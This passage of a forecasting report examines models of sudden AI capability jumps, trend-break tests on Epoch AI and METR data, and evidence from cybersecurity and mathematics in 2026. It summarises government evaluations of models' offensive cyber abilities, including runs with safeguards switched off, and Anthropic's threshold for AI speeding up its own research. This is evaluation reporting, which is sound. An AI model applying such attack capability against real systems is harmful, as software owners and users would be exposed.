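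He called the economic comparison an "irresponsible assumption", and his parameter values are arbitrary. The order of events is more useful than the dates. If feedback is gradual, growth should rise above its trend well before AI can do all the research, so a planner gets less time but more warning. The growth rate changes at the switch, so in this report's terms the switch is a trend break, and *d* controls how abrupt it is. The model has no random element, so it doesn't produce probabilities. To get them, a forecaster would have to assign ranges to *c*, *s* and *d* and run the model many times.

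### Successive S-curves

A new method often improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. Long-run progress can be a series of these S-curves, each starting as an older one flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to ramjets. The record then stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation.

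In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied this idea to METR's time horizons. They described their forecast as a competing hypothesis and still considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their main model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning:

time horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

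Multiplying S-curves that rise one after another can produce nearly exponential growth for years. Ge and colleagues prove that this growth then slows as each curve levels off, and stops after the last one unless another is added. In their fit to 15 leading models, the base curve grows fastest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

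They also fitted one S-curve to the whole record and found that it had already passed its turning point, on 6 June 2025. At that point, an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling and its growth begins to slow. GPT-5, released two months later, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling must have been below about five hours.

Time horizons exceeded that ceiling almost immediately. The data that Ge and colleagues used ended with a model from 19 November 2025. A month later, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. It added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, on 20 February, less than two weeks after the date on the paper. The two-curve forecast did better but was also too low. Until July it matched a trend that doubled every seven months, which would have reached just under seven hours by then, starting from GPT-5's time horizon. By November the best models were managing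 tasks that take people about a working week, so time horizons had not plateaued. METR's long-run exponential trend, which has no plateau, was also too low.

The failure was partly bad luck with timing, but the method made it likely. METR explains that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. Doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. If time horizons double every seven months, early data can't distinguish one S-curve from another whose ceiling is ten times as high and whose turning point comes only 23 months later.

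Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and that their model had more parameters than METR's. The single S-curve had by far the smallest error, but the comparison was bound to favour it because they had chosen its parameters to minimise that error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the time horizons.

Their central point still holds, although the forecast failed. If progress comes from successive methods, an exponential trend continues only if new methods keep arriving, so a forecaster should say how often they arrive. If new S-curves start at random times, the result is much like the basic jump model, except that each jump takes months or years. The steeper an S-curve is, the more it looks like a jump rather than part of the trend.

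For people who don't know what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests expecting it to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and has an estimated 22% chance of ending within the next two. This is the earlier Bayesian formula with a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of zero, which gives 1 − 7/9. The 22% is the chance that the trend changes, whether progress speeds up or stalls. A planner who treats it as the chance of a plateau is assuming that progress can't speed up.

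### Maps of what has to come first

Statistical models have no data on an ability that doesn't exist yet. In the 1960s, planners at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed trend-impact analysis as an early answer to this problem. They extrapolated a trend, listed events that could deflect it and adjusted the forecast for each one's likelihood and size. This is similar to a jump model in which each jump corresponds to a specific event.

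*A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) proposes a more detailed version called judgmental distillation mapping. Experts draw a network in which each node is a technology and each arrow shows that one technology helps to bring about another. The technologies at the edge of the network are near enough for forecasters to estimate their dates directly, for example through a Delphi survey or a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. Each estimate is a range of dates with probabilities. Later technologies are too remote to estimate this way, so their dates are calculated by Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a date for each technology at the edge, follows the arrows to get dates for the others, and repeats this thousands of times.

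Suppose an AI can repair software unsupervised only once it has both a reliable memory and an automatic way to check its work, and each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. If their arrival times are independent, the chance of having both within two years is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If a single breakthrough would deliver both, the chance is 20%. The forecast for each part is the same in both cases, so experts need to estimate how the parts are connected as carefully as when each will arrive.

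Maps like this can produce jumps without assuming a jump rate. The AI can't repair software unsupervised until it has both parts, however much one of them improves, so the ability appears when the last part arrives. An agency can also use the map to decide what to watch for, which it couldn't do with a single yearly rate. If it knew the memory problem was solved, it would watch for the automatic checker.

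However, this method takes a lot of expert time. Gruetzemacher expects a typical map to have six to 20 nodes, and to need a team of forecasters and many AI experts, perhaps once a year. A related method, scenario network mapping, works best with about 20 experts in four half-day workshops. The experts typically come up with several hundred scenarios and keep 30 to 50. Updating a map only once a year might be too slow when time horizons double every few months.

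Gruetzemacher's 2020 dissertation demonstrated two mapping techniques, but demonstrating a technique doesn't prove that the dates it produces are accurate. A map also leaves out whatever the experts didn't think of. In 2018, a map of routes to better mathematics could easily have had no node for training on long written reasoning. Forecasters could add an "unknown method" node with its own random arrival date, which would combine the map with the basic jump model.

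### Fast-growing research topics

An analyst can look for fields that are about to grow instead of asking experts which methods might matter. In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) used citations to sort more than 38 million papers into 91,726 research communities, each working on a narrow problem. They then tried to predict which communities would increase their share of all publications by more than 8% a year over the next three years. If a community had already passed its peak, they measured growth from that peak, so a recovery to its earlier level didn't count as growth.

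Their score for each community combined four indicators, after putting them on a common scale:

- how recent its papers were (weight 0.473)
- how recently its share of publications had peaked (0.292)
- how many of its papers appeared in 250 leading journals (0.113)
- whether it had begun to cite newer work than before (0.100)

They judged the forecasts by the Critical Success Index, a measure from meteorology that divides the number of correct alarms by the total of correct alarms, false alarms and missed events. Their target was 25%, which a forecaster reaches if a third of their alarms are correct and they catch half of the events. Three-day forecasts of extreme weather usually score slightly lower.

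The method did well in computing. Of 3,261 computing communities in 2014 with at least 20 papers, 172 (about one in 19) went on to grow exceptionally. Klavans and colleagues flagged 64.5% of those 172, and 43% of all the communities they flagged grew exceptionally, which gives an index of about 35%. Eight of their top ten picks succeeded, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. The method did much worse in a group of fields that included law, economics and political science, where only 20% of the flagged communities grew exceptionally.

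Klavans and colleagues set the number of alarms at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew exceptionally. Nobody could have known in 2014 how many communities would do so, so a real forecaster would probably do somewhat worse. The good results also exclude small communities, which is a more serious problem for forecasting jumps because new methods often begin there. When Klavans and colleagues included small communities, the index stayed below 25% in every year they tested.

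The indicators mostly measure momentum. Among the larger communities, 18% of those at their peak in 2013 went on to grow exceptionally, compared with fewer than 1% of those that had peaked three or more years earlier. The method extrapolates trends in thousands of small fields and works best once a surge has begun. The 2018 forecast for AI applications included image-generating networks, few-shot learning and word embeddings. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, did not appear in any of its ten labels.

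More papers also don't guarantee more ability, since a field may attract researchers because its problem is fashionable or hard. The method can help an analyst decide which of a hundred thousand topics to read about, but estimating what a breakthrough in one of them would do requires a separate model.

### Whether a jump model can be wrong

A model with a free jump rate and free jump sizes is impossible to refute if people fit it after the fact. If nothing happens, they can say the jump hasn't come yet, and if something does, they can say the model allowed for it. They can also choose the date and size of each past jump, so a model with enough jumps will reproduce any history.

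It doesn't apply to a forecaster who publishes the rate and sizes of jumps and the threshold in advance. In the worked example, the jump model gives a 17% chance of passing the threshold within two years and the smooth model gives 0.1%. If AI passes it, the result favours the jump model by about 180 to one. If not, the result favours the smooth model by only 1.2 to one, so cancelling out one crossing would take about 28 two-year periods without a crossing, or 56 years in a single domain.

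Forecasters can test the assumed rate much sooner by tracking many domains. If 30 independent domains each had a 17% chance of crossing their thresholds within two years, about five should cross, and the chance that none would is 0.4%. A forecaster who had published those figures and then saw no crossings would have to give up the assumed rate. The test would be weaker if the domains were linked, so the forecaster should also say in advance which ones are likely to jump together.

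The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. The commonly used Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million both score almost 1. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalises the one-in-a-million forecast twice as heavily, so it is better for judging whether a forecaster was too quick to rule out a jump.

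A forecaster can also test a forecasting model on the past by hiding the later data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this for time horizons. It fits a trend only to AI models released before AI coding agents took off, then compares the trend's predictions with the time horizons of later models. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen instead hid some of the results on METR's tasks and scored how well each statistical model predicted them. Their test is a good way to choose between methods of measuring time horizons, but it can't show whether a statistical model predicts how next year's AI will perform, because the hidden results came from the same period as the rest.

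A forecast can go unresolved if the test cannot reliably measure the outcome. On 7 April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos, which METR had not yet tested. METR added the model a month later, with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A forecast about a possible jump therefore needs a test that remains reliable well above the forecast threshold.

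Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, 2026) that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated its methods are. They advise planners to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and not to optimise around one estimate. This advice suits jump models because there is no good way to defend an estimate of 17% over one of 12%, but the difference between 17% and 0.1% can decide whether an early protection is worth its cost.

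### When jump models mislead

A common mistake is to count the same progress twice. If the past trend already includes jumps, its drift is too high for a model that adds them separately. In the worked example, keeping the drift at 1.4 and adding the jumps anyway would raise the two-year figure only from 17% to 18%, but it would raise the four-year figure from 44% to 82%.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, also depends on which trend the forecaster treats as ordinary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the doubling time of METR's time horizon as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 131 days since 2023. A model that multiplied the time horizon by 16 would equal just over two years of progress at the slower pace and about 17 months at the faster one. A forecaster who takes a jump rate from one study and a drift from another can easily mix the two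 trends.

Jump models can also predict impossible values. A jump equal to four years of progress can put a test score above 100%, or a program's speed above what its hardware allows. Forecasters should cap jumps where they know of such a limit. On an uneven scale like the time horizon, they should also check that a jump in the measure would mean a jump in ability.

The basic model also gives no warning of a jump. Because its rate is fixed, a jump is no more likely after ten quiet years than after one, and the forecast changes only when people revise their estimate of the rate. A model with a map of prerequisites or a measured feedback loop can do better, but only if someone keeps the measurements up to date.

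The most serious forecasting mistake may come just after a jump. The basic model assumes that progress then continues at its old rate from the new, higher level. But in the historical record, jumps often coincided with a change in the rate itself. If the rate tripled, a threshold that the basic model puts about five years away would be only about 20 months away, and the first few results after the jump might be consistent with either rate.

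## Testing AI capability data for breaks in trend

To find out whether progress has changed pace, an analyst can fit a bent line to the record scores on a capability measure and check whether it describes them better than a straight one. The usual equation is

*y* = *a* + *b*₁*t* + (*b*₂ − *b*₁) × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *y* is the best score at time *t*, and *a* is the level at the start. The score rises by *b*₁ a year until the breakpoint, *τ*, and by *b*₂ a year after it. A computer tries thousands of breakpoint dates, finds the best slopes for each, and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error. If the slope ratio, *b*₂/*b*₁, is two, the pace doubled after the breakpoint.

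A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can change slope and the computer picks the date that fits best. The analyst therefore needs to know how often noise alone would produce such a high ratio. One way to estimate this false-alarm rate is to simulate many noisy records with a constant pace, run the test on each and calculate the share that appear to contain a break.

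### Why a jump and a faster pace look alike at first

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year and the record stands at 160. Three months later, a new model scores 167, which is 3.5 points above the trend. This could be a one-off jump, with the old pace continuing afterward, or the pace could have doubled to 28 points a year. Both explanations fit the new score exactly. Their forecasts differ by 3.5 points after another three months, and by 10.5 points a year after the original record. If each score is uncertain by several points, the analyst may have to wait for two or three more records to tell which explanation is right.

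The slope ratio can also be misleading when the latest record follows soon after the one before. If a model is *J* points above the trend and arrives *d* years after the previous record, the slope between the two models is

1 + *J* / (*b*₁*d*)

times the old one. In the example, a 3.5-point jump gives a ratio of two after three months, but a ratio of four if the model arrives after one month. A high ratio over a short interval may mostly reflect the date on which a company chose to release its model. The equation for the bent line also makes its two halves meet, so it can't represent a jump in level and turns one into a steeper slope.

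### How often the test is wrong

Ho and colleagues tried the method on simulated data before applying it to real models. A typical simulation had 600 models released over ten years, each scored on a quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rose steadily, with some random noise, but in some simulations it began to rise two, four or eight times as fast partway through. They then estimated capability from the benchmark scores alone and looked for a bend in the trend.

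With a moderate amount of noise, a doubling of pace was detected within two to three months when all new models sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

False alarms were common. When the simulated pace never changed, the test still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the test always catches a real doubling. After an alarm, the chance that the doubling is real is

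0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38)

or about 23%. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate it is only 44%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to decide what to investigate further, which seems right. They also simulated only steady trends and lasting accelerations. A record that contains one-off jumps would probably produce more false reports of a lasting change.

### The acceleration of 2024

In real data from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. Their threshold for an acceleration was 2, so the test did not detect one, but the difference between 1.95 and 2 is unimportant. When they included sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

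Epoch AI ran a similar test on its Capabilities Index, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. The ratio had a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1, and the breakpoint ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. A line with a breakpoint scored better than a straight line in 80 to 90% of resamples, depending on the scoring rule.

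The date is a little before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, which is the usual explanation for the break, possibly because the two trend lines have to meet. If reasoning models brought both a jump of about three points and a faster pace, the lines would cross in April, about five months before the jump. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had already raised the record by four points in May. The record had risen unusually slowly before that, by only about 1.5 points in the 13 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore be recovery from a slow period.

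Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one, but a one-off jump fits the same 17 scores almost as well. The table compares all three models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better.

| Description of the 17 record scores | AIC | Implied record on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 10.9 points a year | 48.8 | 161 |
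| Constant 8.8 points a year, plus a 7-point jump in late 2024 | 44.6 | 160 |
| Bend in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year | 43.6 | 169 |

At the end of 2025, these scores could not show whether 2024 had brought a one-off jump or a faster pace. Data from 2026 showed that the trend had broken in 2024 and progress had become faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on 9 November, 14 points above what a one-off jump implied. Epoch AI had changed its scoring method in the meantime, but this moved the scores of recent models by only about one point on average.

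The pace may also have risen gradually instead of changing on one date. A steadily steepening curve would also fit the data better than a straight line, but Epoch AI did not test one. Such a curve implies that the pace will keep rising, rather than hold at its new level as the bent line implies. The record score of 174 is above the bent line's value of 169, which slightly favours the curve, but one score is weak evidence.

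The acceleration may also have happened because companies got better at training models for the tests. To check, Ho and colleagues estimated capability twice, once from benchmarks on which AI companies report results and once from benchmarks they don't mention. The estimates were higher on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units, about two months of progress at the recent pace. A random split of the benchmarks would often produce a difference that large, so there is little sign that test preparation caused the acceleration.

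Progress on other measures sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In a later analysis of four capability measures, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Most of the available measures cover programming and mathematics.

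### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, includes a slope analysis of the company's own models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's ability to attack software.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The resulting scores are not comparable with the public ones. It then looked only at its own models that had set a new company record. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, rather than searching for the best one. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

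Most of that range comes from the length of the interval after the break. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 67.4 figure depends on just two models released two months apart, and a one-off jump produces the highest ratio in that situation. The release dates are also somewhat arbitrary, since Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

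An outside estimate, made by multiplying those two months by the highest ratio, was that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in that time. The scores in Anthropic's chart suggest a smaller gain, from about 153 to 161, which would have taken six months at the earlier pace. Subtracting the two months that passed from both estimates puts Mythos Preview four to seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic later put it 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead.

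Those estimates are more precise than the data justify. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has large error bars. Anthropic dropped groups of benchmarks and models in turn and found the slope ratio fairly stable, but it considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

Anthropic also said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was only about one point above the old trend. That looks more like a one-off jump than a lasting change, but it is weak evidence because Opus 4.7 belongs to a less capable line of models and nine days was far too short for a faster pace to show up in a new release.

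#### Did AI cause the jump?

Anthropic needed to know why progress had sped up because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. It concluded that human research was responsible, and gave four reasons:

- The people who made the main advances said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them much.
- The slope shows how earlier models affected the development of Mythos Preview, and not what Mythos Preview will do for its successors.
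- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less.
- Several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own proved exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence. Anthropic can't publish the details without revealing its research, but it gave more information to outside reviewers. The second reason is correct, but it describes a limit of the test and doesn't show that AI played no part.

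The third reason depends heavily on how much research output affects the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, and Anthropic calculates that doubling the pace would take about ten times that, or fortyfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of research output, the exponent is then about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 1.3 times. Greenblatt, whose forecasts for 2025 were described earlier, estimates that a fourfold gain would speed it up by about 1.75 times. That implies an exponent of 0.4, so a gain of less than sixfold would double the pace. The same survey result could therefore put the threshold far off or quite close. Anthropic was less confident that Mythos Preview was below the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

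### The readings of November 2026

Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a five-point gain takes a little over four months. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 5 September, at least two months before Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 was at most about two months ahead of the trend, measured from the previous record.

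Fable 5.2 was further ahead of the longer trend. A line that starts from the score of OpenAI's o1-mini, 136.6 in September 2024, and rises by 14 points a year reaches about 167 by 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored seven points above that, which put it six months ahead. The line is crude because it depends on a single starting score, but it shows why the two answers differ. GPT-6 Astra was already well above the trend, so Fable 5.2 needed a smaller gain over Astra to get that far ahead. Two records in a row above the trend are better evidence of a faster pace than one, but they aren't enough to distinguish a faster pace from a one-off jump. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

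The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 161 with a range of 158 to 169. Comparisons between models can be more certain than such ranges suggest, because some errors affect every model in the same way, so a five-point gain may be real despite a range 11 points wide. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method that allows direct comparisons. In November, this method gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

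As models improve, the scores also become more sensitive to small technical choices. Tim H (2026) discusses how to handle perfect scores in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On an S-curve, a perfect score corresponds to infinite capability, so an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. Replacing 100% with 99.9% instead of 99% puts the model 50% further above the benchmark's difficulty. That choice hardly mattered when few models got perfect scores, but it could now change how far ahead of the trend a leading model appears.

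### What a general index can hide

A jump in one field moves a general index only a little. As a rough example, suppose cybersecurity tests have a tenth of the weight in an index that rises by 14 points a year. A model that is two years ahead of trend in cybersecurity, and on trend in everything else, would score about 2.8 points higher than expected. That equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress, too little to stand out from the noise. The index can also miss a specialised system altogether. AlphaFold 2, for example, could not have taken most of the tests in the index.

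A second number can capture some of what the index leaves out. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data in which two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first roughly measures general capability, and the second reflects the Claude models' relative strength in coding over mathematics and images. If a company shifted its effort towards coding, its models could improve rapidly at coding while their general score stayed on trend.

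A rise in Epoch AI's index doesn't necessarily mean progress everywhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

An agency could run a separate break test for each domain, but the false alarms would add up. If it monitored ten domains and each test had a false-alarm rate of 14%, the best Ho and colleagues found, it would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. To reduce that to 10%, each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Tests that strict would need more data and would miss or delay some real warnings. The agency could instead use a sensitive test to decide where to run further evaluations, which cost little if the alarm is false, and wait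 for stronger evidence before taking expensive measures.

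## Three domains examined: cybersecurity, mathematics and office work

A capability index can hide a jump in one field, so it helps to look at fields separately. Cybersecurity, mathematics and office work all have usable data, and AI progress seems to have followed a different pattern in each. For each field, this section covers how fast AI was improving beforehand, how far it departed from that trend, whether anyone forecast the departure, and whether the jump spread to other fields.

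### Cybersecurity

AI cyber capabilities were already improving fast, and at an increasing rate, before any apparent jump. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures them much as METR measures software ability, by the length of task a model can complete, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and that it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and got similar results, with doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

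Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within four weeks. Both were well above AISI's trend, but AISI couldn't say how far above because its tasks were too short. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

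Epoch AI estimated the size of the jump by merging about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind its general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five months). Seven months is about one and a half doublings at the pace AISI had measured in February.

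#### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already described. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence for a jump in that skill is weaker.

The recent rise in recorded software flaws may reflect more searching as well as a more capable model. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, including companies that used Mythos Preview to check their own software. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so people were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The security startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

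The software library curl is a useful check because its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, but it had received free credits and so isn't a neutral judge. Epoch AI concludes that the model is better at finding flaws mainly in that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal to a software company whose staff have to read every report.

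#### The case that Mythos was close to trend

Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* uses public data and reaches a very different figure. The newsletter fitted a separate trend to each cyber benchmark and pooled the results, which put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the range. GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months. On CyberGym, a large benchmark of past software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to what the earlier trend predicted.

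Part of the disagreement comes from which version of Mythos Preview people tested. AISI's first results came from an early version, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. CyberGym is also a poor test for a large lead, since Epoch AI suspects that the best models have almost reached the highest score its faulty questions allow. Mythos Preview had a large lead on harder benchmarks that came out later.

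The estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are pooled. Point Estimate took the median across benchmarks, so an enormous lead on three or four tests would hardly change its result. Epoch AI's index responds to such leads, and much of the improvement it shows comes from four sources. A jump in exploiting flaws therefore seems likely, but the estimate of its size depends on a handful of tests, and seven months is a rough figure. The gap is also narrower when price is taken into account. GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token (the unit of text by which companies charge), so someone with a fixed budget might have got more from it.

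The jump also may not have been specific to cybersecurity. On Anthropic's general index, Point Estimate finds the same model five to seven months ahead of the trend set by earlier Anthropic models, well within Epoch AI's interval for its lead in cyber ability. The newsletter's own estimate of the general lead, based on Epoch AI's index, was only one to two months. If Anthropic's index is the better guide, most of the cyber gain could have come from the model's general improvement.

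AISI's simulated attacks show how a threshold can exaggerate a gain. One exercise, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Point Estimate notes that the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached step 28 on its best attempt. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, which is a substantial gain but less dramatic than the first completions suggest. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could get through a well-protected one.

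The stronger version of Mythos Preview later finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The stronger version also finished a second exercise, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement. An agency that tested only the first version would have underestimated the stronger one, even though both have the same name.

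#### Forecasts and spread

AISI had seen the trend steepen, but its curve, which it had never offered as a forecast, didn't predict the April results. Extrapolating from February's updated doubling time would have come closer than using November's estimate of eight months, but it still would have missed them.

The gains spread quickly between leading companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed more slowly. On narrow cyber tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the leading models and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about five, compared with six to ten months in 2025. But both matched models from before the jump, and AISI cautioned that the gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. The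 Decoder reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was still far behind the American leaders in tests of exploiting flaws.

The April models also didn't stay exceptional for long. AISI built harder exercises, and its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. This looks more like continued fast progress than a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, though results from different exercises can't be placed on one trend line.

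### Mathematics

Mathematics saw a jump in 2026 that no other field has matched. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts those resolved by people or machines. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

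At most 31 problems in 34 years is about 0.9 a year, so 32 problems would have taken 35 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' yardstick, the count is therefore more than 34 years ahead of its trend, while neither of the AI measures in AI Impacts' own study had ever jumped by ten years. The calculation may somewhat understate the historical rate, because a problem that stays open for decades has more time to collect mentions than one solved early. That rate would have to be more than three times as high for the jump to fall below ten years.

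AI's progress in mathematics built up over about a year. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon, and that the result didn't necessarily mean AI would do important research. Early in 2026, Scientific American described AI's strength as a kind of mathematical search engine that could find forgotten papers that settled minor problems posed by Paul Erdős.

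In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Ten more advances followed on 1 August, from an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra. By then, many mathematicians were calling the change a phase transition, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

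The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A computer had checked complete proofs for 42%. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

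The zeros of the Riemann zeta function govern how evenly prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. One October paper proved that none has a real part greater than 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. One mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

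#### What forecasters expected

Almost nobody expected this by 2026. The surveyed AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a problem at the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, and even Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Shortly before the wave, Epoch AI was still asking the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve one.

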